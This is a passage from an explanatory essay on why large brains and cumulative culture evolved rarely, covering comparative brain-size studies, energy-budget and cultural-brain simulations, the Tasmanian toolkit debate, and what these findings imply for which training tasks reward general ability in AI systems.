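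Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, repeated the comparison of social and ecological explanations with 83 primate species and 85 carnivores. Researchers had measured the brain volumes by filling skulls with beads. The study fitted regressions with many combinations of social, ecological and life-history measures. The social measures were group size and a four-point scale of social cohesion. The ecological measures were diet, number of food types, number of habitats and home range, which is the area an animal covers in search of food. The life-history measures included lifespan. The regressions were compared using BIC, a score that falls as fit improves and rises with each added variable. A lower score is better, and a gap of more than 6 counts as strong evidence for the lower-scoring regression.

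For whole primate brains, the best ecological model scored −190.8 and the best social model −184.2, where lower is better. The ecological model's lead is smaller than it looks from these scores. Body size accounts for most of the variation in brain size, so the two models explain similar shares of that variation, 88.7 percent for the ecological model and 87.7 percent for the social one. The number of food types a species eats appeared in all five of the best models overall. Unlike DeCasien's team, Chambers and colleagues also found larger brains in species with larger groups, but a model with no social measure did almost as well.

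In one of their results, which went against the foraging account, fruit eaters had a smaller neocortex relative to the rest of the brain than leaf eaters did. Chambers and colleagues note that correcting for size in another way gave different results, which is a common problem in this field. Wartel and colleagues, the critics of Dunbar's number, had already titled a 2019 paper *Whatever you want* because the apparent causes of primate brain growth changed so easily with the choice of data.

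Among carnivores, Chambers and colleagues found no clearly best explanation for whole-brain size. Their best model contained only body mass and fertility, with larger-brained species having fewer young each year. Michaud, Toussaint and Gilissen (2022), in *The impact of environmental factors on the evolution of brain size in carnivorans*, found a clearer ecological pattern in 124 land-living species. Their best model kept only two of the 13 variables they tried and left out both social measures. Species with larger home ranges had larger brains for their size, and species found across more of the world had smaller ones. But these two variables together explained only 12 percent of the variation in relative brain size, and the best predictors differed from family to family.

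Basava and colleagues' cephalopod study, which linked brain size to habitat but not to social life, drew on a search of 3,933 papers on the 79 species with usable brain measurements. The team registered its predictions in advance, basing them on a mathematical model of brain evolution from *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018). In that model, animals that learn alone can evolve large brains if their surroundings are rich in calories. Species that live on or near the seafloor did have larger brains than those of the open water, an effect about two-thirds as strong as that of body size. Brains also tended to be smaller in species that live deeper, where there is less light and food. Species that gather in schools had, if anything, slightly smaller brains than solitary ones, though the uncertainty range included no difference. The same held among squid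 and cuttlefish alone, so the solitary octopuses were not solely responsible for the result.

The data are limited, though. The 79 species are about a tenth of all living cephalopods, and for most of them, brain size was measured in only one animal. Basava and colleagues had no direct measure of how many calories a habitat offers or how hard they are to get, so they used "seafloor" as a proxy for both. They also point out that some species might have evolved large brains first, which then allowed them to move into complicated habitats.

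The primate results have a similar weakness. Isler and van Schaik warned that a richer diet may simply have supplied the energy for larger brains. Tests of behaviour help a little. In Evan MacLean's comparison of self-control, primate species with more varied diets did better, and group size made no difference. This links diet to ability but doesn't show which came first.

### A model that counts the energy

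Comparisons between species can't show why brain size tripled in one lineage. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, instead tried to calculate what size of brain would evolve in an animal with human energy needs, given various kinds of problem to solve.

The model follows a female from birth and divides her body into brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. Each tissue uses energy to grow and to maintain itself. A kilogram of brain uses about 313 megajoules a year, ten times as much as a kilogram of ordinary tissue. Part of the brain's energy goes into learning and remembering skills, and skills bring in more energy. Her energy budget is

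energy = e(x) × K × M^β

where M is her body mass, K and β come from measurements of human metabolism, and e(x) is her efficiency at getting energy, which rises from 0 towards 1 as her skill x increases. At every age she has to split the energy available for growth between the three tissues. More brain now means more skill later, but also less energy for the body and for reproduction.

Her efficiency also depends on the mixture of challenges she faces, of which the model has four kinds. For each mixture, González-Forero and Gardner calculated the growth plan that gives the most offspring over a lifetime when everyone else follows the same plan. They then searched all the mixtures for the one that produced adults closest in size to modern women.

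| Challenge | Example | Share in the best fit | Effect of a larger share on brain size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological | finding food alone | 60% | larger |
| Cooperative | finding food with a partner | 30% | smaller |
| Between groups | two people against two others | 10% | usually smaller |
| Between individuals | outwitting a peer | about 0% | larger or smaller, depending on the returns to learning |

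The best mixture of problems gave a brain of 1.28 kilograms, against 1.31 in real women. The shares in the mixture describe how often the animal meets each kind of problem, so cooperation's 30 percent share does not mean that it caused 30 percent of human brain growth. In the model, cooperation shrinks brains because an animal with a skilled partner can get by with less skill. González-Forero and Gardner compare this with naked mole-rats, which are the most cooperative mole-rats and have the smallest brains for their size.

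Competition has a different drawback. In Gavrilets's model, which has no such detailed energy budget, rivalry can keep rewarding ability after an animal has mastered its surroundings. In the model with the energy budget, rivals also take food. When everyone has a large brain, energy becomes so hard to get that growing a brain or a body may stop being worthwhile, and the best plan is to reproduce early. In some runs, brain size cycled up and down or collapsed. In others, brain size settled, but brains were larger and bodies smaller than ours.

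Even in a hard environment, human-sized brains evolved in González-Forero and Gardner's model only if the returns to learning fell slowly, so that a young person who already knew a lot still gained from learning more. They suggest that culture could have this effect by giving the young more to learn, but their equations don't include culture.

The close match to human size is weaker evidence than it looks. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) lists 26 parameters, 12 of which come from data. Five more, including the cost of learning, were set by hand so that growth curves came out roughly right. The mixture of challenges has three free numbers, and the search adjusted them to match only two values, adult brain mass and adult body mass, which almost any flexible model could do.

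The model's predictions about data it was not fitted to are a better test, and the results are mixed. As expected, species with larger brains take longer to reach adult brain size in the model, from two or three years in *Homo habilis* to over twelve in modern humans. But Neanderthals reach their full brain size hundreds of thousands of years too early, and the brain size of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 grams and almost a kilogram before settling.

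The model also treats social life narrowly. Partners do little besides pool their skills. Nobody has to remember who cheated last month or work out what a rival believes, which are the demands Humphrey and Dunbar had in mind. So the model is good evidence that sharing work can make large brains less necessary, but much weaker evidence that social life as a whole did not matter.

### Can a brain grow without selection for brains?

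*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) traced the path of brain evolution, whereas the 2018 model could give only the end point. The simulation started with bodies and brains like those of *Australopithecus*, an early human relative, and let mutations change how much energy goes to each tissue at each age over hundreds of rounds of evolution. Under the best-fitting challenges, brains evolved from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms.

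The new mathematics also showed where selection was acting. In this model everyone has the same chance of surviving, and fertility depends only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. A larger brain therefore has no direct effect on fitness. It evolves only because mutations that enlarge the brain also tend to raise the follicle count later in life. In simplified form,

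change in brain size ∝ Σ Lⱼ × sⱼ

where sⱼ is the strength of selection for follicles at age j, and Lⱼ measures how far mutations that change brain size also change the follicle count at that age. If every Lⱼ were zero, brains would stay as they were. Hard ecological problems and slowly falling returns to learning work by making L positive at later ages. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore describe the human brain, in this model, as a by-product of selection for fertility.

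This changes less than the word "by-product" suggests. As González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge, the lack of direct selection follows from the assumption that brains never affect survival. A brain in the model still brings in energy, some of which ends up in offspring, and many biologists would call that selection for a better brain. When González-Forero added up indirect effects like these, larger brains raised fitness early on and lowered it slightly near the end. The 2024 version adds that the outcome depends on the starting point. If the ancestors had small bodies, the same challenges could make the brain shrink away, so a demanding environment may enlarge brains in one lineage but not in another.

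### When learning beats instinct

A hard environment doesn't necessarily favour learning, because natural selection can produce the needed behaviour instead. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy pointed out to Patel that a zebra foal runs after its mother within minutes of birth. It has no time to learn how, so it relies on an ability it inherited.

Suppose the surroundings change once every T generations, and natural selection takes G generations to build an instinct that suits the new conditions. The instinct is then wrong for a fraction G/T of the time. A learner spends a fraction d of its life finding out what to do, and the extra brain tissue uses up a fraction k of the benefit. Learning wins when

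d + k < G/T

Suppose G is 1,000 generations, and d and k are each a tenth. If conditions change every 100,000 generations, instinct fails only 1 percent of the time and learning is a waste. If they change every 2,000, instinct fails half the time and learning is much better. Conditions can also change too fast for learning to help. If an animal's surroundings change ten times in its life and each lesson takes a tenth of its life, every lesson is out of date by the time the animal has learned it. Learning is therefore worthwhile only when conditions change too quickly for genes to keep up but slowly enough for a lesson to remain useful.

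The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, uses this trade-off to explain why high intelligence is rare. He thinks a brain searches through a huge number of small programs and keeps those that solve the problems it meets, with no master algorithm behind them. But if a program stays useful for generations, evolution can write it into the genes, and the animal has it from birth. Branwen calls a general learner a "colossally expensive, unreliable, glitchy search process" by comparison, and expects it to lose wherever the niche is stable, the brain uses too many resources or life is short. In Patel's later summary, intelligence evolves only in the narrow range of cases where what an animal must learn matters a great deal but evolution can't build it in.

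This fits the fruit flies that became better learners within a few dozen generations of selective breeding, since wild flies had evidently done well enough without the extra ability. It doesn't fit octopuses well, because they learn flexibly despite their short lives.

Genes can also hold only so much information, so evolution can hard-code a few dozen solutions but not an endless number. For an animal that needs a great many small solutions, most of them only once, general learning may take fewer resources. Branwen made this argument in conversation and gave no data for it. It explains well why so many animals rely on instinct, but it explains less about the difference between a rat and a chimpanzee, because both learn, and the rat's kind of learning could have been enough for a changing environment.

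### Hands, fire and the weight of a brain

Even in the right environment, an animal needs a body that can turn good ideas into food or safety. Patel credits Branwen and Shulman with the view that birds and primates both evolved brains that work better when larger, but that only our ancestors lived in a way that kept rewarding larger brains.

A heavier brain makes it harder for a bird to fly. A chimpanzee's brain weighs about 400 grams, nearly as much as an entire carrion crow. Tightly packed neurons give crows considerable intelligence with only a few grams of brain tissue. Weight may keep their brains small, even if larger ones would make them cleverer.

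Dolphins can carry a heavy brain but have nothing to hold a tool with. Karpathy added that they could not make fire, and that there is probably less to do with materials under water than on land. Without fire, they could not cook, make pottery or work metal. Octopuses have excellent arms for handling objects, but they could not make fire either.

Hands make an animal's good ideas more useful by letting it try them out. There is some evidence for this in primates. Basava and colleagues cite a finding that species that handle objects in more complex ways have larger brains, use more tools and extract more hidden food. The human combination of hands, life on land and a brain the body could carry is harder to test because it arose only once. Elephants have trunks, live on land and can carry large brains, so these conditions may be necessary for human-level intelligence but are not sufficient.

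### Do larger brains help a lineage last?

The cognitive buffer hypothesis holds that large brains help animals cope with change, so large-brained animals should survive bad years better. It has good support in birds. In 2007 Daniel Sol and his colleagues reported that bird species with larger brains for their size have lower death rates in the wild. Mammals and amphibians with larger brains also tend to live longer, although Basava and colleagues mention an analysis of whales and dolphins that found the opposite. The direction of cause is uncertain here too, because a low death rate makes a large brain easier to sustain.

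A trait that helps individuals can still harm their species. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, cites a 2016 analysis by Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues in which larger-brained mammals faced a greater risk of extinction because they reproduced slowly. Slow reproduction also underlies Isler and van Schaik's "gray ceiling". Data on carnivores suggest a similar risk, since larger-brained species have smaller geographic ranges, and according to the palaeontologist David Jablonski, a wide range is the trait that most consistently helped groups survive mass extinctions. However, Michaud and colleagues found no link between brain size and how fast carnivore lineages multiplied.

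Natural selection does little to prevent this kind of loss, because a variant that helps its carriers will spread even if it makes the species more fragile a million years later. Some of the rarity of high intelligence could therefore come from clever lineages dying out rather than from difficulty in evolving them. Nobody knows how many have died out, since behaviour leaves few traces.

Klotz, a philosopher of AI, goes much further, arguing that the survival value of general intelligence is unproven and may be negative. Cyanobacteria have lasted for around three billion years and horseshoe crabs for 450 million, while *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and has already built nuclear weapons. Small animals with broad diets tended to survive mass extinctions, and palaeontologists do not include brain size among the traits they credit for survival. Klotz thinks intelligence may be the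 only biological strategy that endangers the species that have it, and that even an AI system with good values would carry the same danger.

The comparison of ages is unfair because it sets one species against whole groups of species. Fossil mammal species typically last about a million years, and no single species of horseshoe crab has lasted 450 million. Primates as a group go back more than 50 million years. Klotz also picks his simple lineages from the ones that survived, which leaves out extinct ones such as trilobites. His list includes sharks, which have fairly large brains. To show that intelligence makes lineages die out sooner, he would need to compare extinction rates for clever and simple groups of similar size and habits, which the mammal study attempted on a small scale.

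The mass extinctions are a poor test as well. Apes, crows and dolphins all evolved after the most recent one, 66 million years ago, so none of them has faced one. Klotz concedes that no species has yet been intelligent enough to foresee an asteroid and do something about it. His point about self-made dangers is stronger, since humans have created several. But it rests on one species that is still alive, and it concerns how long intelligence lasts rather than how often it evolves.

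Large-brained mammals are vulnerable because they breed slowly, but lost copies of an AI model are quick to replace. The mammals' vulnerability is therefore not evidence that advanced AI is dangerous to itself or to us.

### Which tasks reward general ability in AI?

An AI system's environment is the set of tasks that developers train it on and customers pay for. These tasks determine whether general ability is useful. Training text covers subjects as different as contract law and plumbing. Developers add practice problems with answers a computer can check, such as writing programs that must pass tests. They can then profit from improving whatever paying customers use most.

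From about 2013, many AI researchers trained systems by trial and error on video games, which were something like a stable niche, in the hope that mastering enough games would lead to general intelligence. Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, told Patel that this was "a misstep". He preferred tasks closer to office work, and tried to train a system to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. That also failed, because the system pressed keys almost at random and hardly ever did anything worth rewarding, so it had nothing to learn from. Developers now succeed in training such systems by starting with a language model that can already recognize a web page. A demanding task rewards ability only in a learner that sometimes succeeds at it. Similarly, hard ecological problems enlarged brains in González-Forero's model only from some starting points.

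In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng, Hao and colleagues used 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six fields to test how far practice on one kind of task helps with others. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when they practised on other fields, but they made real progress in logic puzzles, simulation and reading tables only by practising those tasks. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the models' earlier training text contains plenty of mathematics and code but much less of the other three.

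The training method matters as well as the choice of tasks. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that most gains in mathematics did not carry over to other fields. They then trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone in two ways. Rewarding correct answers also improved the model in other areas, while training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at other things. Imitation worked better in the game experiments of Li, Zhang and colleagues, where copying play from a wider variety of games helped more. So a wider range of tasks seems to produce broader ability, though unevenly, and making one task harder is a much less reliable way to get it.

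Branwen's point about hard-coding has a close counterpart in small specialised models. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) trained a network with 7 million adjustable values on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1. It solved 45 percent of them, more than some leading language models of the time that were over ten thousand times larger. The network could not have written a sentence, but it did not need that ability to solve a fixed kind of puzzle.

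Specialised models, much like instincts, make sense when the task stays the same for long enough. If a specialised model costs $90,000 to build and saves 0.9 cents per use compared with a general model, it pays for itself after 10 million uses. A bank that reads the same form 50 million times a year should build one. If the form changes every month, the bank would need a new model after about every 4 million uses, so the general model would be cheaper.

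Branwen also claims that one can nearly always extract from a large model a small one that does a particular task equally well. Results from the Chinese company DeepSeek support a weaker version of this claim. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers trained a mid-sized model on answers written by their largest one, and it scored 72.6 percent on a difficult mathematics contest, close to the large model's 79.8 percent. The same mid-sized model scored only 47 percent when it learned by its own trial and error. Evolution has to find each instinct separately, whereas a developer can build an expensive general model once and then make cheap specialists from it.

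On the transfer test, the supply of tasks is a real counterpart to an animal's environment, and it has a similar effect where tasks are stable and narrow. But many customers can share one AI model, whereas a mouse would have to feed a more intelligent brain from its own food and would use it only for a mouse's problems. Because millions of customers with different problems share the cost of a general model, it can be worth building even if none of them alone needs much intelligence. So the fact that general intelligence was rarely worthwhile for animals is poor evidence that it will rarely be profitable in the AI market.

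Progress could still slow for lack of suitable tasks. A model that already solves every problem in its training set gains nothing from more practice on them, so its ability would plateau however much compute its developers added. Developers, unlike animals, can get past this plateau by paying experts to write harder problems or build new software for models to practise in. That is more difficult in fields such as long-term business strategy, where it may take years to find out whether an answer was any good.

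## Why did cumulative culture take off in only one lineage?

Difficult environments and clever rivals help explain why several lineages evolved flexible brains, but not why only one kept improving its tools for thousands of generations. Social learning, or learning from others, is common in animals. Muthukrishna and colleagues name rats, pigeons, chimpanzees and octopuses among species that show cultural variation. In most such cases, one clever animal could have worked out the behavior alone, whereas a bow and arrow, with its seasoned wood, twisted string and feathered shafts, combines the discoveries of many generations.

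### Three hypotheses and one feedback loop

In the 1980s the biochemist Allan Wilson suggested that clever animals evolve faster because they keep changing their own way of life, a process he called cultural drive. Once a few animals discover a new food and others copy them, any gene that helps them find or digest it becomes useful. The biologist Kevin Laland and others later developed this idea into an explanation of why brains might keep growing (Markov and Markov, 2020, *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*).

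The cultural intelligence hypothesis began as a proposal by Andrew Whiten and Carel van Schaik that culture may have enlarged the brains of great apes other than humans. An ape that grows up among skilled adults can learn more with the same brain, so it benefits more from its brain tissue. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals*, a 2019 review, describes evidence that what animals learn from each other makes them better at finding food and avoiding predators. That should favour brains that are good at learning from others. Other researchers later used the same name for the idea that humans have special skills for acquiring culture.

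In their broader cultural brain hypothesis, Muthukrishna and colleagues treat the brain as a store of useful knowledge, whether the animal discovered it alone or learned it from others. Solitary animals can therefore evolve large brains too, but only social learners can develop cumulative culture.

All three hypotheses involve the same feedback loop. Knowledge helps animals get food and stay alive, which lets them support larger brains. Animals with larger brains hold more knowledge and pass more of it on, so the next generation has more to learn and gains more from being good at learning. Markov and Markov add that knowledge can lengthen life, which gives the old more time to teach the young. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, a 2020 review, argues that people sustain their large brains mainly through learned ways of getting rich food. Customs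 such as marriage also help by leading men to feed mothers and children.

Cultural drive doesn't depend much on whether the animals learn hunting, toolmaking or how to outwit rivals, so it is compatible with most of the social and ecological explanations. It could also explain why returns to learning fall slowly, as González-Forero and Gardner's energy model required. But if the loop were this simple, it should have become a runaway process in every species that learns by copying.

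### A simulation of brains and knowledge

Muthukrishna and colleagues used a computer simulation to explore what might hold the loop back. They assumed that a larger brain in itself reduces fitness, that it can hold more useful knowledge, and that more useful knowledge raises fitness. An individual's knowledge, a, can never exceed its brain size, b, so a brain of size 10 holds at most 10 units of knowledge.

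The chance of dying before reproduction is

d = (b² / 10,000) × e^(−λa/b)

where λ measures how much knowledge helps survival. The researchers interpret a high λ as a rich environment, in which a little know-how brings in a lot of food. An empty brain of size 50 gives its owner a 25 percent chance of dying. If the brain is full and λ is 1, the chance falls to 9 percent. But a full brain of size 25 brings a risk of only 2 percent, so better survival alone does not favour the larger brain. Its advantage has to come from reproduction. Individuals with more knowledge can have a larger share of their group's young, and groups with more knowledge can support more members.

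Each run starts with 50 groups of 10 individuals, who have brains of size 1 and no knowledge. In the main version they all learn alone. Each newborn inherits its parent's traits, with occasional mutations, and first learns either alone or from its parent. It may then learn a second time, either alone or from another member of its parent's generation. One individual in ten moves to a different group, and then some die. Four inherited traits can evolve:

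- brain size
- the probability of learning from others instead of alone
- the probability of learning from someone other than the parent
- the ability to pick out knowledgeable individuals to learn from

Most runs settled down within 200,000 generations, which is five or six million years for a species with human generation times.

A lone learner acquires ζb units of knowledge on average, where ζ is the productivity of lone learning. A social learner acquires, on average, a fraction τ of what its teacher knows, where τ is the transmission fidelity. Individual results vary, so a social learner occasionally ends up knowing more than its teacher. If the next generation copies that individual, the improvement spreads.

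Under most conditions, the simulated species ended up learning mainly alone, and some of them had fairly large brains. Muthukrishna and colleagues compare the most solitary learners to beetles and buffalo. A few species copied others to some extent, as capuchins and chimpanzees do, and a few came to depend on copying almost completely. The researchers counted a species' knowledge as cumulative if a typical member had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the group's average level of knowledge by learning alone. Only species that relied heavily on social learning met that standard.

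### Social learners need something worth copying

The first obstacle to the feedback loop is a start-up problem. Suppose everyone has a brain of size 10 and lone learning fills 70 percent of it, so the average individual knows 7 units. Someone who copies an average neighbour with 90 percent fidelity gets only 6.3 units, and would have done better alone. Copying pays only if the teacher knows more than average. A neighbour with 8 units would pass on 7.2. As long as copying loses anything, then, social learning cannot get started unless learners can find unusually knowledgeable teachers. (Real copying may also save time or avoid danger, which would make it useful sooner.)

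A larger brain also has a start-up problem. A young animal whose brain is larger than its parent's cannot fill the extra space by copying that parent, because the parent never had enough knowledge to fill it. The young animal can fill some of the space immediately by learning on its own.

When Muthukrishna and colleagues started their simulation with only social learners, lone learners quickly took over, because nobody knew anything worth copying. Social learning spread again only after the lone learners had built up some knowledge. As it spread, brains shrank for a while, because copiers could use other animals' discoveries without needing brains large enough to make them. Once most individuals were social learners, brains began to grow again.

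So the ancestors of a cultural species probably had to be good at solving problems alone. Chimpanzees are inventive, which suggests that our ancestors could have met this requirement. The requirement may also explain why culture did not take off in simpler animals that copy each other, such as many fish. They may have invented too little that was worth copying.

### The conditions for take-off

Take-off in the simulation also depended on four quantities that the researchers fixed for each run.

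| Condition | Values tried | Most favourable to cumulative culture |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission fidelity (τ) | 0.75 to 1 | above 0.85 if all start as social learners; almost 1 if all start as lone learners |
| Productivity of lone learning (ζ) | 0.1 to 0.9 | intermediate |
| Richness of the environment (λ) | 0 to 2 | high |
| Reproductive inequality (φ) | 0 to 1 | about 0.01 |

Animals have to learn well enough on their own to create knowledge, but if they learn too well on their own, copying others offers no advantage. The environment also has to be rich enough for the benefits of knowledge to sustain a larger brain.

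The last condition concerns mating. When φ is zero, everyone in a group is equally likely to reproduce, as in a strictly monogamous society, so knowing more than one's neighbours does not bring more young. When φ is high, the most knowledgeable have nearly all the young, as in a society where a few males father most of the offspring. Brains then grow quickly at first, because learning on one's own is the fastest way to know more than others. But the population loses its variation in social learning before there is much to copy, and often dies out. The best value of φ is close to monogamy, with slightly more young for those who know more.

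None of these conditions is very strange by itself, and other animals meet some of them. Take-off could be rare because it requires all of them together, even if no single invention was improbable. Muthukrishna and colleagues call this pathway narrow, but the share of runs that took off is not an estimate of how often it happens in nature, because they chose the range of values and tried no fidelity below 0.75. They also deliberately made social learning harder, because individuals that relied on copying but learned only from their parent missed the second round of learning.

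A bigger limitation is that copying fidelity and mating patterns do not evolve in the simulation. It can show that accurate copying helps culture take off, but not why our ancestors copied more accurately than other apes. Teaching, imitation, tolerance of youngsters and understanding others' intentions could all have contributed. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that some of these abilities first evolved for outwitting rivals and only later improved learning. If so, social competition might have prepared our lineage for culture.

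Markov and Markov found a similar runaway process in a different simulation, in which groups compete for a limited supply of food and individuals compete for shares. The runaway was more likely when some skills helped the whole group and others helped only the individual. Brains grew further if the animals evolved a way to pass on complicated skills as easily as simple ones, which language presumably provides. Markov and Markov also describe a 2006 model by Gavrilets and Vose in which males learn tricks for winning mates. Memory and learning ability stayed low for a long, sometimes very long, time and then rose together in what Gavrilets and Vose called a "cognitive explosion". A species could therefore have everything cumulative culture needs for a long time and show little sign of it.

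### How much fidelity matters

A simple calculation shows why fidelity has such a large effect. Suppose a group invents I new skills in each generation and keeps a fraction f of those it already has. If it has S skills now, the next generation has

f × S + I

The stock stops growing when losses equal gains, which happens at

S = I / (1 − f)

A group that gains five new skills per generation ends up with 50 skills if it keeps 90 percent of its stock each generation, and with 500 if it keeps 99 percent. The difference is tenfold because the share lost each generation falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. Starting from nothing, the group takes about 7 generations to get halfway to 50 skills and about 69 to get halfway to 500.

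This simple model treats all skills as equally hard to learn, ignores the limits of memory and assumes that the rate of invention never changes. But old skills often lead to new ones, as pottery kilns did to metalworking. Suppose instead that each generation invents new skills equal to 2 percent of its existing stock. The stock then shrinks by 8 percent per generation if f is 0.90, but grows by 1 percent per generation if f is 0.99, until something else limits it. A modest improvement in copying can therefore determine whether a culture shrinks or keeps growing.

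### Do brainier primates copy more?

The cultural hypotheses predict that members of larger-brained species learn more from each other. In 2002 Simon Reader and Kevin Laland counted published reports of social learning in primates and found that the number of reports correlated with brain size at 0.69, or 0.36 after allowing for shared ancestry. Lefebvre (2013), in *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, reviews similar results showing that birds and primates that more often innovate, use tools and learn from each other tend to have larger brain regions that support complex behaviour.

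In a larger comparison, *Coevolution of cultural intelligence, extended life history, sociality, and brain size*, Street, Navarrete and colleagues (2017) reported that primates that learn more from each other have larger brains, both absolutely and relative to body size. They then found an error in their body mass data, and in *Correction* (2019) they no longer found support for the link with relative brain size. About 13 percent of the plausible values for that link were below zero, compared with 0.5 percent for the link between social learning and lifespan, which remained well supported.

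The link with absolute brain size remained after the correction. That fits Shultz and Dunbar's review of 44 analyses, in which cognition and social life correlated with absolute brain volume, while diet and life history correlated with relative brain size. Long-lived primates seem to copy more, as expected if a long life makes knowledge more valuable. But in the corrected analysis, the estimated link between social learning and the length of the juvenile period was negative, which fits poorly with the idea that long childhoods evolved for learning from others. All these analyses depend on published reports, so Street and colleagues had to correct for how much scientists had studied each species.

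*Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, a 2017 paper, raises a different objection. Information can spread only in a group, but group living has serious disadvantages for primates, and they seem unlikely to accept those just to exchange information. The paper also cites a study of female baboons in which foraging skill at weaning, around age one, predicted lifetime reproductive success. If the important skills are in place by then, later learning from the group may add little. But this is one study of one species, and a baboon's diet may take less learning than a chimpanzee's. The objection about group living is less damaging, because animals may live in groups for protection and learn from each other as a side benefit, which would be enough to start the feedback loop.

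### Experiments on copying

Experiments can compare copying abilities more directly. In 2012 Lewis Dean, Kevin Laland and colleagues gave groups of capuchins, chimpanzees and nursery-school children a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the one before and giving a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage, and no capuchin reached it in 53 hours. In five of eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children showed and told each other what to do, copied each other's actions and shared their rewards. Children who received more of this help got further.

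Thomas Morgan and colleagues (2015) tested which kinds of help matter. They had 184 adults learn to strike sharp flakes from stone, as human ancestors did more than two million years ago, and pass the skill along chains of learners. Teaching improved the results, especially when the teacher could speak, but watching alone did not. This supports the view that fidelity depends on more than observing others closely. However, the participants were modern humans, so the experiment cannot show when teaching or language evolved.

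### Population size and the Tasmanian case

A group can keep a skill as long as at least one learner in each generation masters it. If each learner has an even chance of doing so, five learners will all fail about once in 32 generations, while 20 learners will all fail about once in a million. Larger groups should therefore lose fewer skills.

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, used a related idea to explain the history of Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, the simplest toolkit of any people known at the time. Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers. The Tasmanians apparently once had more kinds of tool. At the Rocky Cape site, there was one bone tool for every three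 stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago.

In Henrich's model, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

where α is the typical loss in copying and β measures how much the learners' results vary. Skill increases only if N is greater than

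N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

A skill with α/β = 7 needs about 620 learners to survive, while a harder one with α/β = 8 needs about 1,670. Henrich put the number of learners for a typical skill in isolated Tasmania at roughly 800, since only adults of one sex would have practised it. If there had been 4,000 learners before the sea rose, people would have kept both skills. With 800, they would have kept the easier one and gradually lost the harder one.

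The same formula shows why a large population cannot make up for very poor copying. If α/β is 20, a species needs about 270 million learners. If better copying halves the ratio, it needs about 12,000. No ape population has ever reached 270 million, but a network of connected human bands might reach 12,000.

Henrich argued that a harsh climate could not explain the losses, because the people of Tierra del Fuego lived about ten degrees further south and had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothes. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. The Fuegians also stayed in contact with larger populations to the north.

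Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) rejected this account in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They note that bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After giving them up, the Tasmanians still made woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and shell necklaces, which were all harder to make. Even the apparent loss of fishing is uncertain. Henrich himself mentions a suggestion that the fish bones at old sites came from the stomachs of seals.

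Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that everyone copied the best person, because children in small societies learn mostly from their parents. If they learn only from their parents, population size makes no difference. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that people usually learn first from their parents and then from somebody better, such as a famous hunter. Henrich's original paper had already included such a mixture and found the same threshold, but only by assuming that children who copy their parents lose no skill on average. The objection weakens the model without refuting it, because if these children do lose some skill, a larger group can make up for the loss. The group would need roughly twice as many people if half of all learners copied only their parents.

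Comparisons between living or recent societies give mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause of complex tools. Two of them, one covering ten island societies in Oceania and the other covering 45 small-scale farming and herding societies, found that larger populations had more complex tools. The other six did not, and four of those found a link only with environmental risk, such as the danger of a failed food supply. Even the positive results are hard to interpret, because larger societies also have more specialists, who can practise a difficult craft full-time.

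Henrich and colleagues replied that the negative studies used census figures, while the theory concerns the number of people who share knowledge. A band of 50 that trades and marries with its neighbours may belong to a network of thousands. Their reply is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test because researchers seldom know how large these networks were. Islands are a better test because the sea limits contact, and one of the two positive results comes from islands.

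Population size probably affects how much knowledge a culture can retain. Tasmania is weak evidence for this, but experiments support it. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had people in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game. Larger groups were better at preserving the complicated net design and improved their designs more often. Population size is less likely to explain why cumulative culture took off in humans and not in chimpanzees, because everyone in these studies could already teach and talk.

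### Do other animals accumulate culture too?

The stepwise changes in New Caledonian crow tools may be a case of cultural accumulation outside our lineage, and an experiment on homing pigeons is a clearer one. Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro (2017) repeatedly replaced one bird in a pair with an inexperienced one. The pairs' routes home became more direct over five of these "generations", and ended up better than those of birds that flew alone or with the same partner throughout. In 2024 Alice Bridges and colleagues reported that bumblebees could learn to open a two-step puzzle box from trained bees, although none worked it out on their own.

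These results are evidence against any claim that only humans can build on what others have learned. But a pigeon's route can't get better than a straight line, and people trained the bees that taught the others, and had to add an extra reward to get them through the first step. Other animals may accumulate a few improvements to one habit before losses or the limits of the task stop them. In the simple calculation above, these species would have a low f and real but small cultures. It therefore seems more likely that humans crossed a threshold in an ability other animals have to a lesser degree than that we have a unique faculty, and this explanation also fits the feedback loop better.

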